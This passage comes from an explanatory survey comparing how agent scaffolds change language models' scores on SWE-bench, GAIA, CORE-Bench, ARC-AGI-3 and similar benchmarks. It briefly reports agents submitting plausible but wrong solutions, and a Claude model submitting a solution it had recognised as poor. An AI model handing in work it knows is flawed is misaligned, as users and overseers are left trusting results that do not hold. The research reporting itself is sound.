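*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from an accepted change that resolved a reported issue and came with tests, where at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. The model receives the issue report and the project as it stood before the repair, and must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The patch succeeds if the failing tests now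 pass and the tests of existing features still do. On average, a project has 438,000 lines of code, and the human repair changed 33 of them.

In the first baselines, a keyword search picked files that resembled the issue report and put them into the prompt. The model then wrote a patch in a single reply, with no way to look at other files. Claude 2 fixed 1.96% of the issues this way and GPT-4 Turbo 1.31%. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Only 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches were in a form that the patching program could apply. A scaffold can therefore improve a lot on these baselines just by finding the right file and getting the format right.

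Most later results come from two subsets of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks that are more self-contained, mainly bug fixes. SWE-bench describes the other, SWE-bench Verified, as 500 tasks that people checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

### SWE-agent and its commands

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) introduced a set of commands designed for language models, much as code editors are designed for programmers. In an ordinary Linux shell, changing a few lines in the middle of a file means rewriting the whole file or writing an awkward search-and-replace command, and neither displays the result. In SWE-agent, the model gives the first and last line numbers and the new text, and the scaffold makes the change and displays the new version. If the edit contains a syntax error, the scaffold discards it, shows the error and prompts the model to try again. Other commands open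 a file in a 100-line window or search the project and return at most 50 results. The scaffold also shortens all but the last five command outputs to one line each.

With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 12.47% of the full benchmark, more than nine times its score with keyword retrieval. The SWE-bench Lite results separate the effect of the commands from the effect of being able to act at all.

| GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite | Issues fixed |
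|---|---|
| Keyword retrieval, one reply | 2.7% |
| Loop with a Linux shell | 7.3% |
| Loop with a Linux shell, plus an example run in the prompt | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent without the example run | 16.3% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points is the difference between the last row and the second, so it includes the benefit of the example. The designed commands alone added 7 points when both setups included an example and 9 when neither did. The shell, the loop and the example together had already added about 8 points.

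Yang and colleagues also changed one part at a time. Removing the edit command lowered the score the most, from 18.0% to 10.3%, while removing only the syntax check lowered it to 15.0%. Displaying whole files instead of 100 lines lowered it to 12.7%. A search tool that showed one match at a time, as many text editors do, scored 12.0%, worse than the 15.7% with no special search command, because GPT-4 tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or context. With 300 tasks, a drop of three points is nine issues, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

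None of the commands contains information about any particular bug. But the designers chose them after watching GPT-4 Turbo fail on practice tasks, and the syntax check handles some of the error recovery. GPT-4 Turbo needed that help, since an edit's chance of eventually succeeding fell from 90.5% to 57.2% once the first try had failed. Some of this drop must come from difficult edits failing more often, but it also fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors in the record lead to more errors.

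### A pipeline in which the model chooses nothing

A few months later, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether software repair needed an agent in the first place. Their program runs the same steps for every issue:

1. The model receives a list of the project's files and names the suspicious ones, and a text-similarity search adds more.
2. The model sees an outline of those files and picks out classes and functions, then the exact places to edit. The program samples four sets of places.
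3. The model writes ten patches for each set, 40 in all.
4. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs these and the project's existing tests on the patches, then picks a winner by majority vote among those that do best.

Agentless is a pipeline in which the model never decides what to do next, yet with GPT-4o it fixed 32.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per issue. SWE-agent with the same model fixed 18.3% at $2.53 per issue. Agentless also used fewer tokens, about 78,000 per issue compared with 498,000 for SWE-agent, so extra computation doesn't explain its higher score.

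Selection explains part of it. With majority voting alone, Agentless fixed 25.7%, and with the existing tests as well, 27.0%. The new tests supplied the rest, although they were far from reliable: of the 213 that reproduced a bug, only 94 accepted the correct human repair. A perfect evaluator choosing among the 40 patches would have reached 42%. But even with four patches per issue in place of 40, the pipeline fixed 80 issues, or 26.7%. GPT-4o could evidently do the parts of the job better than it could organise them. (SWE-agent's designers had tuned it for GPT-4 Turbo, so a poor match with GPT-4o may account for some of the difference.)

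A high SWE-bench score shows that a model can find and repair bugs, but it is evidence of latent agency only if the scaffold let the model choose its actions. Some of the best-known coding scores of reasoning models came from Agentless, a procedure in which the model takes no actions. According to Xia and colleagues, OpenAI used it to present the coding performance of GPT-4o and o1. The benchmark's team, SWE-bench (2025), notes that OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.

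### A hundred lines of code

In 2025 the SWE-agent team reversed its earlier approach with mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell and the bare loop from the failing-test example, with no edit command, file viewer or search tool. Its main class is about 100 lines of Python. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified in this loop. SWE-bench now has a separate leaderboard where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models.

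A shell-only loop had been clearly inferior for GPT-4 Turbo, but it was nearly as good as any other scaffold for Claude Sonnet 4. The model fixed 65% of SWE-bench Verified in the shell-only mini-SWE-agent, and Anthropic had reported 70% with a scaffold it did not publish. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pimpale and colleagues had found a gap of 29 points on the same benchmark between a simple scaffold and the best public one. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, since the best public scaffold was selected from many and Anthropic's was a single scaffold. Gaps also tend to shrink when scores are high, but a drop from 29 points to 5 is still large.

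The clerk from the first section could run mini-SWE-agent with almost no manual, so premise 3 of the argument for latent agency is closer to being true here than in any earlier case.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI sell much more elaborate scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and have tuned them to their own models. Many people assumed METR was underestimating these models by running them in its own general-purpose scaffolds. In February 2026 METR compared the two kinds of scaffold. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in plain ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which makes the model rate several proposed actions before each step.

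Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also basically a loop, but the model can start copies of itself to search code or plan. Both have longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, and these prompts include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

Claude Code had a longer time horizon than the scaffold it was compared with in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Each bootstrap sample draws tasks at random from the original results, with repeats allowed, and both horizons are recalculated from that draw. Repeating this many times shows how much the winner depends on which tasks were in the suite. Claude Code won about as often as it lost, so the data give no reason to prefer either scaffold. The other comparison leans towards Triframe, which came out ahead in about 85% of samples, but a conventional two-sided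 test would require around 97.5%. Neither result proves that the scaffolds are equally good, because the horizons are so uncertain that a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

METR names several limits:

- Claude Code may have needed more tokens than its budget of 8 million. METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed.
- GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for Codex, might do better in that scaffold than GPT-5 did. METR doubts that it would double the horizon.
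- METR's adaptations of both products were still rough, and prompts against giving up early might have helped moderately.
- People mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes along, whereas METR's agents worked alone.

The transcripts illustrate the last point. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once discovered at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model was reluctant to uncheck items on its to-do list, so the list may have kept it following a bad plan.

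An earlier test partly answers the objection about GPT-5-Codex. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model in the Codex line, at under an hour in the Codex scaffold and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own. The two runs used different sets of tasks, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but there is no sign that the model does better in OpenAI's own scaffold.

### What a scaffold still changes

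Comparisons as controlled as METR's are fairly rare. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies 13 open-source coding scaffolds by their source code, points out that earlier studies of agents' behaviour ran different agents on different models, so it is impossible to tell whether the scaffold or the model caused a difference.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, an ICML workshop paper, Vats and Golev (2026) avoided this problem by running two models in each of three scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks, with almost identical instructions.

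| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Changing the scaffold moved the success rate by 0 to 8 points, and with 50 tasks even an 8-point difference is barely distinguishable from chance variation. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

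That factor is somewhat suspect. Goose and OpenCode took similar numbers of turns, so the gap must come from the tokens used per turn. Goose's total works out to only about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Such a low figure is hard to believe for a scaffold that sends its instructions and the growing record to the model at every call. Vats and Golev mention differences in how the scaffolds count tokens as one likely cause, and Goose reports only a single total. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, whose logs are in the same format, differ in token use by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

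How the models failed is more relevant to latent agency. By the researchers' classification, the two models submitted plausible but wrong solutions on 6 and 8 tasks in OpenHands-SDK and on none in the other two scaffolds. Whether the same model stopped when stuck or submitted a bad answer changed with the scaffold, even though this looks like a trait of the model. The setup explains part of the pattern, since OpenCode had no turn limit and its longest runs could end only by running out of time.

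Scaffolds also change from week to week. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's scaffold for its Qwen models. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. The share of issues fixed ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases scored highest. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest, mostly because the newer releases called the model more often and sent a longer prompt each time.

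Much of the 16-point range is probably noise rather than an effect of the scaffold. The two attempts at a task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in each release's score. The scores of 35 identical releases would then span roughly 10 points by chance. The ten-minute limit on each task may also have lowered the scores of later releases, which took more steps.

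The releases differed much more in how often the model produced any patch, from 52% to 94% of tasks. The scaffold strongly influenced whether the model submitted a patch but had less influence on whether the patch was correct, a pattern also seen in the types of failure Vats and Golev recorded.

### Two explanations for thinner scaffolds

One explanation for the success of a hundred-line loop is that agent training taught models skills that scaffolds used to supply. GPT-4-era models would rerun a failed command unchanged or assume that a command with no output had never run, so designers wrote code to handle these mistakes. Training can remove them directly. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train codex-1, a version of its reasoning model o3, to keep running tests until they passed, among other things. An older model would have needed a retry rule in its scaffold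 to do this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes the same training for GPT-5-Codex.

The other explanation is that models became more competent, and a model that understands code and shell commands well enough doesn't need a special editor. On this view, the agency could still be latent, since the aids only made up for weak programming skills.

A clean test would give some copies of one pretrained model reasoning training and others agent training. Researchers would measure how well each copy does the separate parts of a repair, such as writing the fix when given the faulty function, and then run it both in a bare loop and with SWE-agent's commands. If agent training explains the change, the commands should help less after that training, even in copies that have not improved at the parts. If competence explains it, the commands should help less as skill at the parts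 rises, with or without agent training.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports part of such a comparison, for a model fine-tuned to work in SWE-agent. The task was to write a missing method. With ten steps allowed in the scaffold, the fine-tuned model beat the original. When both models received the file directly and wrote the method in one reply, the fine-tuned model no longer beat the original, and both scored higher than they had in the scaffold. The fine-tuned model needed up to 75 steps in the scaffold to match its single-reply score. So the training taught it to work in a loop without making it better at writing code, as the first explanation predicts. DeepSeek-R1 also fits this explanation, because it was much better than V3 at contest problems but hardly better as an agent. But Yandex's reasoning stage greatly improved software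 repair once the model had also had agent training, so competence probably accounts for some of the change too.

Companies have made the question harder to settle by training models and scaffolds together. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Gabriel Chua as saying that Codex models "are trained in the presence of the harness", meaning the scaffold, and that tool use, execution loops and repeated checking are part of how they learn to operate. Premise 1, that the model had no agent training, is false for such a model. Testing it in a bare loop doesn't help, because the model keeps what it learned from the scaffold. If training with the scaffold rewarded planning and checking, the model may also plan and check in mini-SWE-agent, and a researcher who looked only at mini-SWE-agent's hundred lines of code would wrongly conclude that the model had always had this capacity. METR's results suggest that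 these habits carry over well, since Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did as well in unfamiliar loops as in their makers' own products.

Joint training also distorts uplift, because a scaffold's instructions can duplicate what the model has already learned. AI Engineer (2025) summarises a talk in which Fioca distinguished a model's intelligence from its habits, such as gathering context before an edit and testing afterwards. When GPT-5 came out, some developers kept prompts from older models that required looking at every file before any change. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 to gather context, so the old prompts made it gather far more than the work required.

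## One model in several scaffolds: GAIA, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and ARC-AGI-3

METR found no clear difference when it moved Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 between scaffolds, but it tested only those two models on one suite of tasks. On other benchmarks, changing the scaffold has shifted a single model's score by 30 points or more.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, which call for web searches, file reading and reasoning over several steps. Starace had registered the design and the predictions publicly before collecting any data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Each model attempted every question three times in each of these scaffolds:

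- ReAct, the basic loop of reasoning and tool calls.
- Planner-actor-rater, which calls the same model in three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan without tools, then works from a fresh prompt that contains the plan.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, excluding runs cut short by a software fault. Level 2 questions are harder than Level 1 questions.

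| Model | Level 1: ReAct | Level 1: planner-actor-rater | Level 1: planner-then-executor | Level 2: ReAct | Level 2: planner-actor-rater | Level 2: planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 48 | 23 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 79 | 79 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 81 | 84 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 | 83 | 84 | 69 | 75 | 86 |
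| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The largest gap, Opus's at Level 2, is 28 points, but this depends on what one assumes about the faulty runs. An error in how Anthropic's service reported failed web requests ended 314 runs, all in the two scaffolds with a planner. These included 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 runs in planner-actor-rater. The gap is 28 points if those 43 would have succeeded about as often as the others, 14 if all would have failed, and about 31 if all would have succeeded.

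Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The Claude models fit this prediction at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. If the faulty runs are counted as failures, however, Opus's Level 1 gap exceeds Sonnet's. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the strongest Claude model, depended on its scaffold the most. The strong models from other companies had smaller gaps at Level 2, 17 points for Gemini and 6 for GPT-5.5.

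But ReAct also gave the model a web browser, while the other two scaffolds provided a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools, as Starace acknowledges. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, Opus's Level 2 gap shrinks from 28 points to 1. Sonnet's and GPT-5.5's gaps are about 4 points, Gemini's is 11 and Haiku's is 26. At Level 1, Haiku's gap is 25 points and no other model's is above 3. With equal tools, Haiku, the weakest model, was by far the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, roughly as Starace had predicted.

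The experiment also ran every model with reasoning mode off to limit costs. A separate planning step may add less when a model already reasons at length before acting, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use.

The planning scaffolds appear to have added some persistence. At Level 2, runs with a failed tool call still ended in a correct answer 57% of the time with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor, compared with 38% with ReAct. The rater can send a bad answer back, and a written plan may remain useful after a step fails. The browser may also have produced errors that were harder to recover from.

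*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar spread on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-4o's score varied by 27 points across four scaffolds, and ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models. But the test used only 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

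*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of results, from 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks have a scaffold that earlier researchers built for them. On some benchmarks, the team also ran a "generalist" scaffold, which had the same general tools and prompts whichever benchmark it was run on.

The specialised scaffolds usually beat the generalist one. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data, the specialised scaffold won 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, it won 11 of 12. However, the examples in a specialised scaffold for τ-bench included actual tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they threw those results out. This was an extreme failure of premise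 3, since the scaffold had supplied some of the answers.

Gundlach and colleagues analysed a later version of the leaderboard, with 18 models, to see whether models or scaffolds mattered more. They first predicted each accuracy score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which accounted for 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the generalist one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They compare this saving to two years of falling prices for running AI models.

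Scaffolds also changed which model looked best. Gundlach and colleagues compared the rankings on GAIA in two scaffolds and found that any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the order mostly stayed the same.

### Claude Code on CORE-Bench

The leaderboard's most striking case emerged in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard when the leaderboard's team tested it with CORE-Agent, the specialised scaffold. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. The team checked this and published the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

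| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

Opus 4.5 also cost less in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page gives a total of $87, and its *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page gives $169 for CORE-Agent.

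After correcting mistakes in the grading, the team raised the Claude Code score to 95%. This score isn't comparable with CORE-Agent's 42%, which comes from the old grading. Some of the mistakes had penalised correct answers reached by an unexpected route, and they had been hard to notice while the best agents scored around 20%.

The team offers two possible explanations for the jump. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may hold back stronger ones. METR's result favours the second explanation, because Opus 4.5 did about as well in METR's plain ReAct loop as in Claude Code. However, METR's tasks were different from CORE-Bench's, so running a plain loop on CORE-Bench would be a better test.

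### How the model can matter more

By contrast, Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues, found that among closed models, the choice of model explained more of the overall variation than the choice of scaffold, according to the summary in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*. The scaffold still mattered for any given model. The study ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks.

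Those two findings are compatible because a scaffold can help one model and hurt another. Suppose model A scores 40% in one scaffold and 50% in a second, while model B scores 70% and 60%. Each scaffold averages 55%, so the scaffold alone explains none of the variation in scores, even though changing it changes each model's score by 10 points. The model explains 80% of the variation, and the remaining 20% comes from how well a model and scaffold suit each other. Kapoor and colleagues found a pattern like this on a web-browsing benchmark, where Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models in SeeAct.

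The choice of scaffolds matters too. Exgentic used existing agent designs without adapting them to solve each benchmark's tasks. The leaderboard mostly compares a generalist scaffold with one built for the specific benchmark, which is likely to produce bigger differences.

Gundlach and colleagues' adjustment for cost also makes the scaffold look more important. If a model scores 50% in two scaffolds but spends $10 in one and $1,000 in the other, the scaffold makes no difference to accuracy. After the adjustment, the cheaper scaffold looks far better, because a $1,000 run would normally score higher. The adjustment can also hide part of what the model contributes, since developers' prices per token differ by a factor of more than 100 and stronger models tend to cost more. It is a sensible way to measure value for money but is less suited to measuring what a model can do.

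The regression also favors scaffolds because most of them ran on a single benchmark, so the estimate for each one can fit that benchmark closely. Each model, however, gets one estimate for all the benchmarks, so a model that is excellent at programming and poor at browsing the web gets an average that describes neither ability accurately.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 30,859 runs from the leaderboard and from another collection, the Harbor Index. It finds that changing the scaffold can change an evaluation's conclusions, and that adding more tasks doesn't always make the evaluation more reliable. A simple formula shows why. If σₛ is the typical amount by which a scaffold happens to suit or hinder a model, and σₜ is the same for a task, then the error in a model's average score is roughly

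√(σₛ²/m + σₜ²/n)

for *m* scaffolds and *n* tasks. Take σₛ as 5 points and σₜ as 40. With one scaffold, going from 100 tasks to 10,000 reduces the error only from 6.4 points to 5.0. Running the original 100 tasks in four scaffolds reduces it to 4.7, with a twenty-fifth as many runs.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores higher by using fewer actions. People can solve all of the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%.

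By November the best models had caught up, at least in some scaffolds. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, which it achieved in a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Another post by Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard scaffold.

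The adapted scaffold, called the Provider Adapter, contains no hints about the games. It changes which parts of the model's own output carry over from one move to the next. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's report on the previous version of the model, explains that the standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

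| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort barely affected Astra's performance with the adapter, but it made an enormous difference in the standard scaffold, where a little reasoning was worse than none. One possible reason is that a model with its reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the standard scaffold keeps. On games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

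OpenAI had complained about the standard scaffold before. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in it, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes to the scaffold discarding the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI turned on the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed context, and published the result as *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. It argued that commercial developers fit their scaffolds to each model. ARC Prize replied that a shared scaffold without special settings keeps the comparison fair, and it now reports both scores.

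Both sides are measuring something real. The standard scaffold tests whether a model can identify and record what it will need later, which is a form of persistence through lost context. The adapter makes this much less necessary. Neither the scaffold nor the adapter supplies ideas about how to play, so premise 3 nearly holds on this test, even for the score of 100%.

Astra also built its own aids. In the standard scaffold, it invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and the moves it planned. In a separate trial with a scaffold that let it run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. In Voyager, by contrast, researchers wrote the basic functions for mining and fighting.

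Discarding old reasoning was among the changes that improved DeepSeek-R1's practice results in METR's tests, perhaps because R1's reasoning was so repetitive. Whether a scaffold should preserve reasoning therefore depends on the model, and a rule chosen for one generation can seriously handicap the next.

### Does uplift grow with competence?

If scaffolds release abilities that a model already has, stronger models might be expected to gain more from them. The CORE-Bench result seems to fit this, since the newest model gained 36 points from a change that lowered Opus 4.1's score by nine. On GAIA, stronger models gained less at Level 1, and there was no clear pattern at Level 2.

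Percentage points can mislead when comparing how much a scaffold helps different models. Suppose a scaffold multiplies every model's odds of success by 2.7. A model that solves 5% of tasks then rises to about 12%, one at 50% rises to 73%, and one at 95% rises to 98%. The benefit in odds is the same for all three, but the gain in percentage points is largest for the middle model. Starace suggests a ceiling of this kind as one explanation for Opus's small gap on the easier questions and large gap on the harder ones.

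Results with small models vary widely depending on what the scaffold does. In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, where an agent carries out everyday tasks across nine simulated apps. The model often lost passwords and access codes, called functions incorrectly, or repeated the same failed correction. Their scaffold also used the model as a summariser and a corrector. The summariser condensed the record while preserving details such as access codes, and the corrector revised the agent's code without seeing the conversation, so that it wouldn't continue an earlier mistake.

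Success rose from 5.4% to 8.9%, or from 9 to 15 of 168 tasks. That increase could easily be chance, and judging by the percentages, all 15 tasks were at the easiest of three difficulty levels. McClendon and colleagues also cite another group's experiment in which the same model averaged about 15% without any added memory. They attribute the higher score to that group's four attempts per task. But an average over four attempts should be about the same as the success rate on one, so something else in the setup must have mattered more than the new scaffold.

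The gain was much larger in a programming test. itayinbarr, in *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, ran a compressed version of Qwen3.5-9B on the 225 exercises of Aider Polyglot, which cover six programming languages. The model solved 19% in Aider, an existing coding scaffold, and an average of 46% over two runs in little-coder, a scaffold designed around the weaknesses of small models. Little-coder does a lot of supervising:

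- It refuses to let the model overwrite an existing file and tells it to make an edit instead. This happened on about 57% of exercises.
- It cuts off reasoning after 2,048 tokens and makes the model write a solution.
- It repairs badly formatted commands and breaks repetitive loops.
- It adds short notes on tools and algorithms when they seem relevant.

The model solved 69 exercises only in little-coder and 11 only in Aider, so it clearly had more programming ability than its Aider results showed. But Aider allowed just two replies per exercise, while little-coder allowed up to 20 turns with tools, so part of the gain came from a longer loop and more computation. The notes on algorithms also weaken premise 3. The scaffold was not tested with individual parts removed, so the contribution of each part is unknown.

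Gains of this kind should shrink as models improve. A strong model doesn't need a rule against destroying its own files, and in the last section a hundred-line loop was nearly enough for Claude Sonnet 4. Scaffolds that depend on the model's own judgement can help strong models more. Compared with ReAct, planner-then-executor raised Gemini's score on GAIA Level 2 by 17 points and lowered Haiku's by 7. Haiku's score probably fell because it wrote poor plans and followed them, though its tools had also changed. Voyager, which relied on the model to write working code, likewise did far better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

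So whether uplift rises or falls with a model's competence depends on the scaffold. Weak models gain most from scaffolds that make up for missing skills, but a scaffold that gives a model more room to use its skills helps only if the model already has them.

### Why changing the scaffold can't test premise 1

All of these comparisons keep the model's training fixed, so, like the bare-loop tests in the last section, they can't show whether an ability was there after pretraining or was added later by developers through agent training. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would score 100% with the Provider Adapter in either case.

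The small models don't avoid this problem. They are less capable than the leading models, but they may still have had plenty of agent training, and neither study rules this out. DeepSeek-R1 is a better candidate, and it did poorly on the leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues identified the models with the best accuracy for their cost on each of nine benchmarks, and R1 was the only model that didn't qualify on any of them. They also found that raising a model's reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. Both results fit METR's finding that stronger reasoning doesn't automatically make a better agent.

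For a model that has had agent training, changing the scaffold can still show how much of the work the model does itself. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) recommends testing agents with increasing levels of help, from an open instruction that leaves the agent to find a method, through a list of useful skills, to a fully scripted procedure that it only has to carry out. More help may raise an agent's score while making it less autonomous. In the paper's experiments, the same model produced only plans in a weak scaffold but usable results in a strong one.

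Testing premise 1 requires the reverse design, which keeps the scaffold fixed and varies the training. METR's GPT-4 experiment came close to this.

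## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: evolutionary search around a language model

In most of the scaffolds compared so far, the model chooses its next action, but in Google DeepMind's FunSearch it only writes programs. In each call, the model is given two short programs and told to write a better one, and the call ends once it has. FunSearch still found mathematical objects larger than any previously known, which shows that a scaffold can make new discoveries with a model that only supplies ideas.

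### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, paired a pretrained language model with an automatic evaluator. The user writes the evaluator and a skeleton, which is a complete program except for one function that starts out trivial. A loop then improves that function:

1. FunSearch takes two high-scoring programs from its database.
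2. It puts them into a prompt that asks for an improved version.
3. The model writes a new function.
4. The evaluator runs the program and scores the result.
5. If the program works, FunSearch stores it with its score and starts again.

FunSearch divides its database into "islands" of programs that develop independently. It periodically clears the islands with the worst programs and restarts them from better ones, which keeps the search from settling on one early idea.

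FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem, which concerns lists of *n* digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no lines, and the problem is to find the largest one. For lists of four digits, the largest cap set has 20 lists. For lists of eight digits, there are 6,561 possible lists, and FunSearch found a cap set of 512, where the largest previously known had 496.

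The model wrote a function that gives each list a priority, so it didn't have to write down 512 lists. The skeleton went through the lists in order of priority and added each one that didn't complete a line. Even a poor function therefore produces a valid cap set, though a small one.

Only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of size 512, and at that rate about 24 runs are needed for an even chance of at least one success. A related search, for the "admissible sets" from which mathematicians build cap sets in very high dimensions, took about two million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that such a search costs $800 to $1,400. They usually used Codey, a Google model for writing code, but also tried StarCoder, an open-weight model with 15 billion parameters.

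They used the admissible-set problem to test what each part of FunSearch contributed, with five runs per version:

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |

The average size of the sets is better evidence than the number of successes, since a difference of two to none could easily be luck. The average fell most when evolution or the skeleton was removed.

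The researchers also replaced the language model with random edits to the code. After more than 50 million programs, the random version was at least 240 elements short of the full set of 3,003. This was much worse than either language model. It was still better than the researchers had expected, which they attributed to the skeleton and the evolutionary loop.

FunSearch could not find the full 3,003-element set without human help. While studying its solution to a smaller case, the researchers noticed a symmetry, so they restricted the larger search to sets with that symmetry. Both successes in the table came after this change.

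### The arithmetic of search

Suppose one proposal in 10,000 improves the current program. By the selection formula from the first section, the chance that 20,000 independent proposals include at least one improvement is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. No call needs memory or persistence, and the calls could all run at once on different machines. A bad proposal wastes only the compute spent on it, whereas an uncorrected error in a long sequential task can ruin everything after it.

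Repeated sampling alone becomes impractical when a good program needs several rare changes. If it needs two, and each appears in one proposal in 10,000, both appear together in about one in 100 million. A loop that saves the first change and builds on it needs about 20,000 proposals, 10,000 for each change.

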